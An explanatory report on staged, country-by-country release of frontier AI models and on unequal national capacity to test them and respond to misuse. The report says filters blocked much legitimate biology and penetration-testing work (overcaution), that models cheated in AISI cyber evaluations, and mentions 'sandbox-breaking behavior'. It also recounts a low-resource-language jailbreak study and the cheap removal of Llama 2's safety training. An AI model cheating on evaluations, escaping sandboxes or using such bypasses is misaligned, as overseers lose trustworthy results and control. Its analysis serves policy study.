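# Staged and delayed release of powerful AI across countries with unequal safety capacity

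## What does it mean to stage a release between countries?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what any developer can build at the time. The company that trains one decides who may use it, on what terms and from what date. In a staged release, the company makes the model available in steps, to more users or with more of its abilities at each step. In a country-by-country release, each step adds a country or group of countries. For example, people in one country might be able to use the model in March, while people in another wait until September or never get it.

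Developers have staged releases since 2019. Staging them between countries adds a difficulty, because countries differ in how well they can check a model and deal with the damage if somebody misuses it. Whether that difference should decide which countries get a model first is a question of policy and fairness, but the answer also depends on how companies release models.

### How a model reaches its users

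Most people use a model through an app or a website. The model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the user sends a request and receives only the answer. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the same hosted model. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data. Under trusted access, the developer restricts either route to vetted partners, organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. A developer can also release an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines.

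*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges these options on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. At the fully open level, the developer publishes the training data and the other components too. One level is "gradual or staged" release, although this describes movement along the scale more than a place on it. The important factor for staging is how much control the developer keeps at each point.

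| Form of release | What the user gets | Can the developer limit use? | Can it monitor use? | Can it withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App or website | Answers only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API | Answers inside the user's own software, sometimes fine-tuning | Yes, including caps on volume | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted access for vetted partners | The same, often with looser safeguards | Yes, organisation by organisation | Yes, with known users | Yes, organisation by organisation |
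| Downloadable weights | The model itself | Weakly, and only before the first copy spreads | No | No |

The last row differs in kind from the rest because the developer loses control of the model once it is downloaded. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release: watch usage, cap it, spot anomalies, revoke an account, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open weights as having "no undo button". The built-in safeguards can also be removed. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing.

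Vetting the people who download a model's weights offers limited protection, because they can pass the file on. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion first and publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release began.

Hosting has drawbacks for users, and they are more serious when the host is abroad. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that controlled access can expose what users type to the provider and can shut people out through price or eligibility rules. A hospital that relies on a model hosted in another country sends its questions to a company it does not control, and that company can end its access.

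Publication does not guarantee use either. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, whether the developer has made a model available, from access, whether a given person can use it. It calculates that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware required at least eight specialised chips, costing about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting computers is cheaper at first, and smaller models can run on a personal computer. Still, a university in a poor country may get little from weights it is free to download.

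A developer can stage a release between countries only while it hosts the model. It can host first and publish the weights later, once it is confident that the systemic risk is minimal, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends. But it can't publish weights in Norway and keep them from Peru. In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) conclude more generally that a poor access decision made anywhere creates risks everywhere for an indefinite time.

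### Staging by user, by capability and by country

Staging by user means that some people or organisations get the model before others. Cybersecurity is the usual example, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls deliberately favouring defenders "differential access". It recommends that developers promote low-risk abilities to everybody, manage access to riskier ones through identity checks and monitoring, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default, with exceptions for a few selected defenders.

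Staging by capability gives everyone some access, but early or ordinary users get a less capable version. A developer can release a smaller model first, or release one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the earlier Fable 5 system passes certain risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which cannot do the harder reasoning they need.

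This kind of staging is only as effective as the filter, because anyone who defeats the safeguards on the public version effectively has the restricted version. Anthropic had found no critical failure of this sort in Fable 5.1 when it published the card, and it accepted that its filters would block some harmless work to get a wider safety margin.

Staging a release by country means that access depends on a user's location or an organisation's nationality. In practice, this condition is usually combined with the other two. Mythos 5.1 went at first only to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), so a user needed both a vetted purpose and the right country to get the looser safeguards. A developer can also offer restricted access across many countries. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) records that in June 2026 Anthropic extended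 Project Glasswing, its programme for an earlier restricted model, to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

In an invented example, a developer in the country of Arden has a model that writes ordinary software well and is also very good at finding ways to break into computer systems. In March it opens an app in Arden and neighbouring Belmar, with a filter that sends any request about break-ins to an older model. The same week, it gives twelve Arden banks the unfiltered model. A hospital network in Belmar passes the same checks as the banks and gets the unfiltered model in June. The filtered app does not open in a third country, Corvia, until September, and no Corvian organisation gets the unfiltered model that year.

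A bank in Corvia has waited six months for the ordinary product and longer for the tool that would help it find its weak points. The developer could have opened the filtered app in Corvia in March and held back only the unfiltered version. That delay would have been much milder, and an objection to withholding both versions does not automatically apply to it.

### From GPT-2 to tiered access

The history starts with GPT-2, a text generator that looks primitive today. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but withheld the full version, citing malicious uses, and published only the weights of a small version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*,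 Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that the nine months gave OpenAI time to study each model before releasing the next, and gave the public time to learn to distrust what it reads. During those months, four research organisations worked with OpenAI on misuse, detection and bias.

OpenAI based its decision to release the full model partly on what it had learned during the staged release. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the version before it 6.72, and OpenAI gave that small difference as one reason for going ahead. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it is hard to say what that proves, since OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. The delay also did not prevent others from developing the capability. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups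 that had replicated GPT-2. Each step made weights available worldwide at once, so the episode tested staging by capability and, to a small extent, by user, but not by country.

Later proposals made this experiment more systematic. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, partly because auditors picked by the developer may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued for controlled, arm's-length use through the cloud instead of open publication.

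Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, criticized companies for still deciding model access ad hoc. OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not specify what made a party trusted. Kembery and Reed propose a Responsible Access Policy, a published procedure with at least three elements. The company tests what the model can do under each style of access (chat, fine-tuning, full weights), assesses the risk that each category of user poses, and commits in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking a group's access.

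Toh and Jain would go further by moving the decision out of the company. Their scheme has three tiers. Systems for learning have limited abilities and are open to all. Systems for exploration are for researchers and businesses, with registration required as the abilities grow. Frontier systems are available only to vetted organisations and can never be downloaded. A system is placed in the highest tier indicated by its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, or its purpose and safety record. National AI safety institutes would administer the tiers at home, and an international standards body would publish common criteria.

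None of these schemes sorts users by their country's capacity. Kembery and colleagues name governments, auditors, researchers and the general public among the groups that might get different access. Toh and Jain base their tiers on the system and its use, regardless of where the user lives. They also assume that a country has an institute able to run the tiers, and do not say who would run them in a country without one.

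### Three reasons why a country waits

The story left out why Corvia waited until September. There are three possible reasons, and it matters a good deal which one is true.

Perhaps the developer chose to hold back because it worried that nobody in Corvia could respond to a wave of AI-assisted fraud. It may also have expected few paying customers there, and a company can easily present that commercial motive as concern for safety. A developer that cites safety should therefore give people reasons they can check. It should say what Corvia lacks, how it found out, what would change its mind, and whether it would hold back from a lucrative market with the same weakness. Corvians cannot vote the company out, but published commitments of the kind Kembery and Reed want would at least give them something to hold it to.

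Or perhaps Arden's government ordered it. The usual instrument is an export control, a rule that requires a licence before a technology may go to foreign countries or people. In June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5, as Enterprise AI World reported in *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*. A government has authority over what its companies send abroad, and it can defend such an order by showing that supplying Corvia would endanger people in Arden. That defence has nothing to do with Corvia's interests, so Arden needs a different argument if it claims to be protecting Corvians from a tool they can't handle. I think that argument requires at least the consent of Corvia's government.

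The wait may instead come from Corvia's own law, which requires an assessment before a company may offer the model there. Özcan and colleagues describe the EU's AI Act as one of the most comprehensive laws of this kind, and China has applied rules to generative AI services, open and closed alike, since 2023. The people who bear the delay can also repeal the law, so the justification is the ordinary one for any domestic law, that its protection outweighs its burdens. Outsiders may think the Corvians have chosen badly, but the decision belongs to the Corvians.

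These distinctions are hard to apply to real cases. A developer that skips Corvia to avoid the paperwork is making its own choice, but in response to a law, and the developer and the government will each blame the other. When Axios reported that Anthropic would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, an outsider could not easily tell how much of the resulting order of release was the company's idea.

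### Safety infrastructure

Releasing AI to countries in order of readiness requires a definition of readiness. A country's safety infrastructure is its means of testing AI models, preventing and repairing harm from their misuse, and holding their providers to account.

Testing means that people in the country can examine a model themselves, in the local languages and against local systems, instead of relying on the developer's claims. It takes skilled staff, computing power and access to the model, preferably before release. Coping with misuse is mostly older work, much of which has little to do with AI. It includes keeping software up to date, having police who can investigate fraud, and having a team that can get a hospital running again after an attack. Authority over providers means that a public body can demand information from a company, order it to fix a fault or stop a service, and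 enforce the order even when the company's offices are abroad.

A country can be strong in one of these and weak in another. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that the United Kingdom had a public institute that evaluated advanced models but no framework aimed at open-weight ones. They described China's binding rules on AI services as dealing mainly with matters such as content and intellectual property, with less emphasis on testing advanced systems for unexpected behaviour. Anyone who ranks countries on a single scale of "readiness" has to decide how much testing skill makes up for missing legal power, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

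A staged release could reach countries with stronger safety infrastructure first. The argument for this order is that a country that cannot test a model or contain its misuse will probably suffer more from an early release, and may not even notice the harm at first. But the same country may have the most to gain from better defensive tools, and attackers who already have the model can target it from abroad. Kembery and colleagues also warn that restricting access can delay safety research, because researchers need a model to study. Making countries wait until they can test frontier models could therefore keep them from getting the practice they need to learn how.

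## How unequal are countries' means of testing AI and coping with its misuse?

Countries differ in all three parts of safety infrastructure: testing, coping with misuse, and authority over providers. Only a handful of governments can test a frontier model before its release. The United Kingdom is the best equipped, but it depends on American developers to hand over their models. Nigeria has little means of testing such a model, yet it has blocked one foreign technology service nationwide and fined the owner of another $220 million.

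### Public bodies that test frontier models

The UK tests models through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside its technology ministry. In mid-2026 AISI listed more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year (about $88 million), priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion, and access to leading models before release. Its tests cover help with cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, the strength of safeguards, and influence over people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) calls AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates frontier models. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million.

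The United States spends far less, although most of the leading developers are American. Its testing body started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). IFP, a think tank in Washington, put the centre's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, including $10 million from Congress and part of a loan. IFP estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the government's AI Action Plan. IFP puts the cost of each technical employee at roughly $350,000, so $15 million pays for about 43 people and leaves nothing for computing. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027.

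IFP also calculated that the US would need to spend $850 million a year to match the British effort as a share of government spending. That is a poor target, because testing a model costs a larger government no more than a smaller one. Comparing the absolute amounts, $15 million and $88 million, is more useful.

American testers have still had wide access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that the centre had agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) added that older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing on renegotiated terms. By November, however, the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Albanian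 by *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*. The lack of published research also affects other countries, because governments without their own testers depend on what others publish.

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and India have also set up institutes, and the European Commission's AI Office evaluates models for the EU. But the number of institutes is a poor measure of capacity, because one that writes guidance counts the same as one that spends weeks attacking an unreleased model.

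A tester's budget also affects its results. In July 2026, the UK institute warned that low-budget evaluations can understate what a model can do in cyberattacks (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model that fails to break into a system in a few attempts may succeed if the tester pays for many more. An institute with little money will therefore tend to underestimate how dangerous models are, since attackers may spend more than it can.

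Skilled people are just as necessary. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. IFP points out that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's working to learn whether it solved a task properly, forced its way through, or failed because the task was broken. A country can download a standard test and run it in an afternoon, but the score may mislead anyone who can't do that reading.

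### Testing without an institute

Researchers in most countries test models with whatever access and equipment they can find. An early 2025 Brookings essay about African AI safety researchers cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African data science platform. Only 1% had their own graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large models. Another 4% paid to use one through the cloud, and most of that group could afford no more than $1,000 a month, which bought about two hours a day on an older Nvidia A100. The remaining 95% worked on ordinary laptops or used free services with tight limits.

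Brookings also puts the price of an A100 at 75% of annual economic output per person in Kenya. That would be roughly $1,500, far below the chip's usual price, so the true share was probably higher. Electricity is also less reliable in sub-Saharan Africa, where countries have 87 blackouts in an average year, compared with one in North America.

The shortage of chips extends well beyond Africa. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that sell computing to anyone), and 30 of those countries offered GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. Researchers in countries without GPU regions can rent foreign machines, but then they send their test material abroad and pay in foreign currency.

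Chips matter most for open-weight models, which testers have to run themselves. The UK and US institutes jointly evaluated one of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. Any government with the machines and staff could have done the same. A researcher with a laptop can examine a hosted model once the company grants access, but the obstacle is often a lack of trust. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher interviewed for the Brookings essay, said that he meets scepticism when he asks for access to models. A developer could remove that obstacle for much less than it would cost to build a data centre in Nairobi.

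The essay advises African researchers to pool their computing power, to seek money from the larger funds for AI in health, farming and education, and to specialise in tests that developers neglect. This is sensible, although the specialists would still depend on companies choosing to give them access.

A country can also rely on another country's testing. In April 2026 the British technology secretary said that many governments wanted to learn from AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The prime minister has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A British result on whether a model can write working attack code should hold in Ghana, because the code is the same. The result is less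 useful for judging whether the model will help a fraudster write convincing messages in Twi.

### Safeguards in other languages

Brookings notes that developers test mostly in English, even when their models work in many languages. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University showed why this is risky. They used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests, which OpenAI's GPT-4 almost always refused in English, into less common languages such as Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. An attacker who tried several of these languages got a harmful answer to 79% of the requests, compared with fewer than 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date and developers know about the trick, so the figure may not apply to current models.

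National institutes later ran a broader joint test, led by Singapore with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, and published the results in 2025. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages: English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. More than 6,000 newly translated prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Both people and another AI model graded the answers.

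Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI grader. The grader's uneven reliability makes the problem harder to fix, because automatic grading makes it cheap to test in dozens of languages. If the grader misjudges answers in Telugu, somebody has to pay Telugu speakers to read them. The results also come from only two open-weight models, so they are limited evidence about the closed systems that most people use.

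People who speak a poorly tested language probably face more harm from an ordinary release, and their government may be the only one with a reason to look for that harm. Withholding the model from their country would not close the safety gap in that language, because someone in London can type a request in Zulu as easily as someone in Durban. The developer has to fix the problem with help from people who speak the language, and a country such as Kenya can contribute to that work without a large institute of its own.

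### Coping with misuse

The Global Cybersecurity Index, from the UN's telecommunications agency, compares countries' laws, technical bodies such as response teams, national strategies, training and cooperation. It relies heavily on governments' own reports. Its 2024 edition put 46 countries in the top tier, including Kenya, Ghana, Rwanda and Tanzania alongside the US and the UK. Those governments have done real work, but the index mostly records whether a country has a response team, which doesn't show whether the team would help a hospital on the night of an attack.

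The Global Health Security Index scores countries on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, based mainly on public documents. In October 2019 it ranked the US first and the UK second. Both then had more covid-19 deaths per head than many countries ranked far below them. Plans help less when leaders hesitate or the public doesn't trust them, and the same could happen in an emergency caused by AI.

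Both indices give little information about control of DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order. Companies that sell it can check orders for dangerous sequences, but these checks have long depended largely on voluntary commitments. A country with no such companies relies on checks made elsewhere, and a careless supplier in one country can serve a customer in another.

The number of trained people is a closer measure of actual capacity. In *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, Gorsky (2026) gives 2023 estimates from ISC2, a professional association, of 8,352 cybersecurity workers in Nigeria, 57,269 in South Africa and 482,985 in the United States. That is about 4 per 100,000 people in Nigeria, 90 in South Africa and 140 in the US. South Africa is much closer to the US than to Nigeria, so "African capacity" is a misleading category for deciding who gets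 a model. Headcounts don't measure skill, and Gorsky thinks these understate today's African numbers, but no plausible correction would close the 35-to-1 gap between the US and Nigeria.

The gap matters because not all defences are easy to copy. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. One team can write the repair for everybody, but each site still needs someone to hear about it, install it and check that nothing else has broken. A country with 4 specialists per 100,000 people will take longer to repair all its sites than one with more.

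Fraud also depends on local conditions. Gorsky reports that deepfake incidents rose by more than 260% in a year in South Africa and now make up nearly a tenth of fraud attempts in Kenya, though the South African percentage is hard to interpret without the number it started from. His stronger point is that tools trained on other countries' data and languages work poorly against fraud on African mobile-money systems, so a government can't solve the problem just by buying them. He also mentions coordinated African police operations that closed thousands of fraud schemes within months, so countries with few specialists can evidently achieve a good deal by working together.

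Even rich countries remain exposed. Britain's October budget included £154 million for cyber defences, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in national systems, £40 million for a unit to investigate rogue AI agents, and £165 million for biosecurity, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. A month later, a cyberattack forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. The prime minister said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The new money is unlikely to have had much effect by then, so the attack doesn't show whether the programmes work, but it does show that having a large testing institute had not made Britain's ordinary public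 services safe.

In the United States, part of the problem was that Mythos did not reach some of those who most needed it. IFP found that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access weeks after the model's release.

### Authority over providers

Britain's experience in 2026 shows how much a country's testing can depend on others granting it access. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute had been among a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release. In September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, though comparable American organisations had it, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that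 month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reports that by 12 October the British AI minister was saying the institute would keep its early access.

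The institute lacked a legal right to the models, and its skill and budget had not changed in those weeks. The US government has more influence because the companies are on its soil, although its testing also depends on agreements. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put the American centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, an administration can reshape the centre as it likes. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), the administration has also declined to publish its framework for AI security, which makes it hard for other governments to judge what an American review involves.

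The EU has chosen legal duties instead, and its AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and ultimately restrict them. Nearly every government has no frontier developer in its territory, so it has to rely on controlling access to its market. It can fine the company, order internet providers to block the service, or require a local office as a condition of doing business. These threats are more effective when the market is large. A company facing a costly demand from a small country may leave, and the people the rule was meant to protect would then lose the service.

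No regulator can recall an open-weight model once people have copies. Gomes adds that the EU's strictest duties apply mainly to models trained with computing power above a very high threshold, and many smaller models that people can run and alter at home fall below it.

### Britain, the United States and Nigeria

| Country | Testing | Coping with misuse | Authority over providers |
|---|---|---|---|
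| United Kingdom | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million a year; early access, with interruptions | Large new budgets for cyber defence and biosecurity; still suffered a serious attack on a ministry | Tests by agreement; most frontier developers are American |
| United States | About $15 million in 2026; early access by agreement with five developers | About 140 cybersecurity workers per 100,000 people; uneven access among its own agencies | Most leading developers on its soil; has suspended a model's release through export controls |
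| Nigeria | No comparable public body | About 4 cybersecurity workers per 100,000 people | No frontier developer on its soil; has blocked and fined foreign platforms |

Nigeria's entry under authority shows that a poorer country can still be strong in some respects. In June 2021 its government blocked Twitter after the company removed a post by the president. The government lifted the block seven months later, saying that Twitter had accepted its conditions, including registering in the country. In 2024 Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million over its handling of users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine the following year.

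Governments can also misuse their power over a provider. The court of the West African regional bloc ruled that the Twitter block was unlawful. A developer that treats the ability to shut down a service as a sign of readiness might reward governments for censorship. The fine over personal data is better evidence of readiness, because a public body investigated a specific wrong and had to defend its decision before a tribunal.

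A country can be strong in one of the three parts and weak in another because each has different origins. A government can build a testing institute in a few years by hiring about a hundred specialists and persuading companies to cooperate. Preparing hospitals to recover quickly from an attack takes much longer and involves thousands of people who may never think about AI. Authority over an AI company comes from a country's laws, the size of its market and whether the company has its headquarters there, and a government controls only the laws.

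Britain has a larger budget for testing AI than the United States but less power over developers. Nigeria ranks last of the three on testing, though it has a stronger record of exercising authority than many richer countries that have never tried to enforce a decision against a foreign platform.

The right order also depends on what the model can do. If a model makes telephone fraud easier, Nigeria's banks and police matter more than a laboratory that studies dangerous biology. If a model helps people design a pathogen, disease surveillance and checks on DNA orders matter most, and weak checks in one country also endanger its neighbours. A developer could reasonably judge a country ready for the first model but not the second.

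## Who received the restricted models of 2026, and in what order?

Large American companies got the first restricted model of 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute got it for testing. In June Anthropic announced an expansion to organisations in more than 15 countries, but the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait until September. By November, security teams could apply for the newest version themselves. Anthropic said it chose organisations by how much damage an attack on their software could do. This criterion explains the first list fairly well but the later ones less well, because from June the US government also had a say in who got access.

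### The first organisations to get Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to release the model to the public. It had already used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. The company wanted the organisations that maintain the most important software to find and repair the flaws first.

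The project had twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. All twelve have their headquarters in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, but Anthropic did not name them, so some may be foreign. The company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

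The British institute's tests suggested that Anthropic had reason to be careful. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network with no active defenders, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The US National Security Agency also had the model through Glasswing, according to a US official cited by GovCon Wire. Independent researchers find many of the flaws in other companies' software, but even American ones did not get the model.

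### The countries and owners that Anthropic excludes

Some companies could not have joined Glasswing, however important their software was. Anthropic offers its services only in certain regions, which do not include China or Russia. In September 2025, seven months before Glasswing, it extended the ban to companies with majority owners in excluded regions, wherever those companies operate. Under that rule, a firm in Munich that is 60% Chinese-owned cannot use Claude.

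The ban covers all of Anthropic's models, including the harmless ones, so it was not a judgement about Mythos. It also takes no account of a country's safety infrastructure. Anthropic's announcement of Glasswing named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and a company under one of those governments might have to hand over what it learned from the model. But the ban also puts people elsewhere at risk. Lenovo's engineers have to look for flaws in its computers with weaker tools, and a flaw they miss endangers owners in Warsaw or Nairobi.

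### The June expansion

On 2 June Anthropic said it would extend Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were in industries that had few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not explain how the estimate was made.

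This criterion makes it hard for organisations in small countries to qualify unless they export software or equipment. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so even an attack that shut down its whole electricity grid would fall below the threshold. South Korea has a similar population, but Samsung can qualify easily because people all over the world use its products. The criterion makes sense for a company trying to protect as many people as possible with a limited number of places. But the Kenyan grid operator still has to wait for access, and other organisations' early access will not help repair software that only Kenya uses.

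Anthropic did not name the countries. Enterprise DNA (2026) listed 14: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. None are in Africa or Latin America. The list warrants caution because it is incomplete and the same article counted the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as a partner three months before the agency could use the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA had received access.

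The number of foreign organisations that were soon using the latest model may be smaller than the June announcement suggests. Each one first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Ten days after the announcement, Anthropic suspended the model's successor, Mythos 5, everywhere because of a US export order. When the government partly relented at the end of June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune 2026).

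### The EU's wait

The European Commission had been asking for access for several weeks when Anthropic made ENISA a formal offer in late May. EU officials had met the company's executives in San Francisco the week before. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including what access Anthropic would get to EU systems through Mythos, according to diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*. This was a reasonable concern, because an agency that uses a hosted model to look for weaknesses in its own systems may show the host where they are.

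Months of argument followed over how much of the model ENISA could use, and how. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the American restrictions made the talks harder, and that foreign institutions' access remained uncertain even after the White House eased the restrictions. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it.

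The EU waited five months from the announcement of Mythos Preview, or three from the launch of Mythos 5, the starting point Euronews used. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, but ENISA did not get it. The EU was negotiating terms, Anthropic was deciding what to offer, and the US government was restricting what Anthropic could supply, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to each.

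### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners that already had Mythos Preview. Glasswing partners therefore kept their access when the next model came out, and organisations that had missed the first round had to keep waiting. Anthropic told Axios that it was working on a standard way for others to apply but had no clear timeline.

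The split meant that countries without access to Mythos could still use most of the model's abilities. A programmer in Colombia, for example, could use Fable 5 to write software but not to produce working attack code.

The filters also block a lot of legitimate work, including most biology research and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with the owner's permission. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with the latest version, Fable 5.2, than with Fable 5.1, and it considers the newer safeguards just as strong, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Better filters narrow the gap between countries with Mythos and countries without it, even if no more countries get access.

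### From invitation to application

Anthropic first widened access to Mythos by offering some of its results without the model itself. From 21 August, Claude Enterprise customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask for a way to exploit the flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this arrangement is much less risky than direct access. In October, the company began offering open-source projects free, regular scans with its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026).

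A developer worried about misuse in a particular country could offer scans there long before offering the model. But scans are less useful than the model to a security team that has to investigate an attack in progress or test a whole network.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out who can join each one:

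- Defense Access covers work such as investigating attacks and analysing malicious software. Companies, universities, government bodies and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply, and Anthropic aims to reply within a few days.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the applicant has permission to test. Only organisations qualify, and the review can take a few weeks.
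- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks. It is for a small number of organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews these applicants together with the US government, but existing Glasswing members can move in without a new review for the models they already use.

The tiers differ a good deal in practice. Anthropic gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. Under the ordinary public safeguards, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded with Defense Access, and 34 succeeded with Red Team Access. A country whose security teams all have Defense Access may therefore appear to have the same model as the United States, even though its teams can use only a small part of the model's hacking ability.

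All three tiers included Mythos 5.1, which until then had gone only to certain American organisations. Applicants still have to come from regions that Anthropic serves. The published conditions for the lower tiers mostly concern the applicant's work and identity. If a grid operator in Brazil applied for the top tier, American officials would have to take part in reviewing its application.

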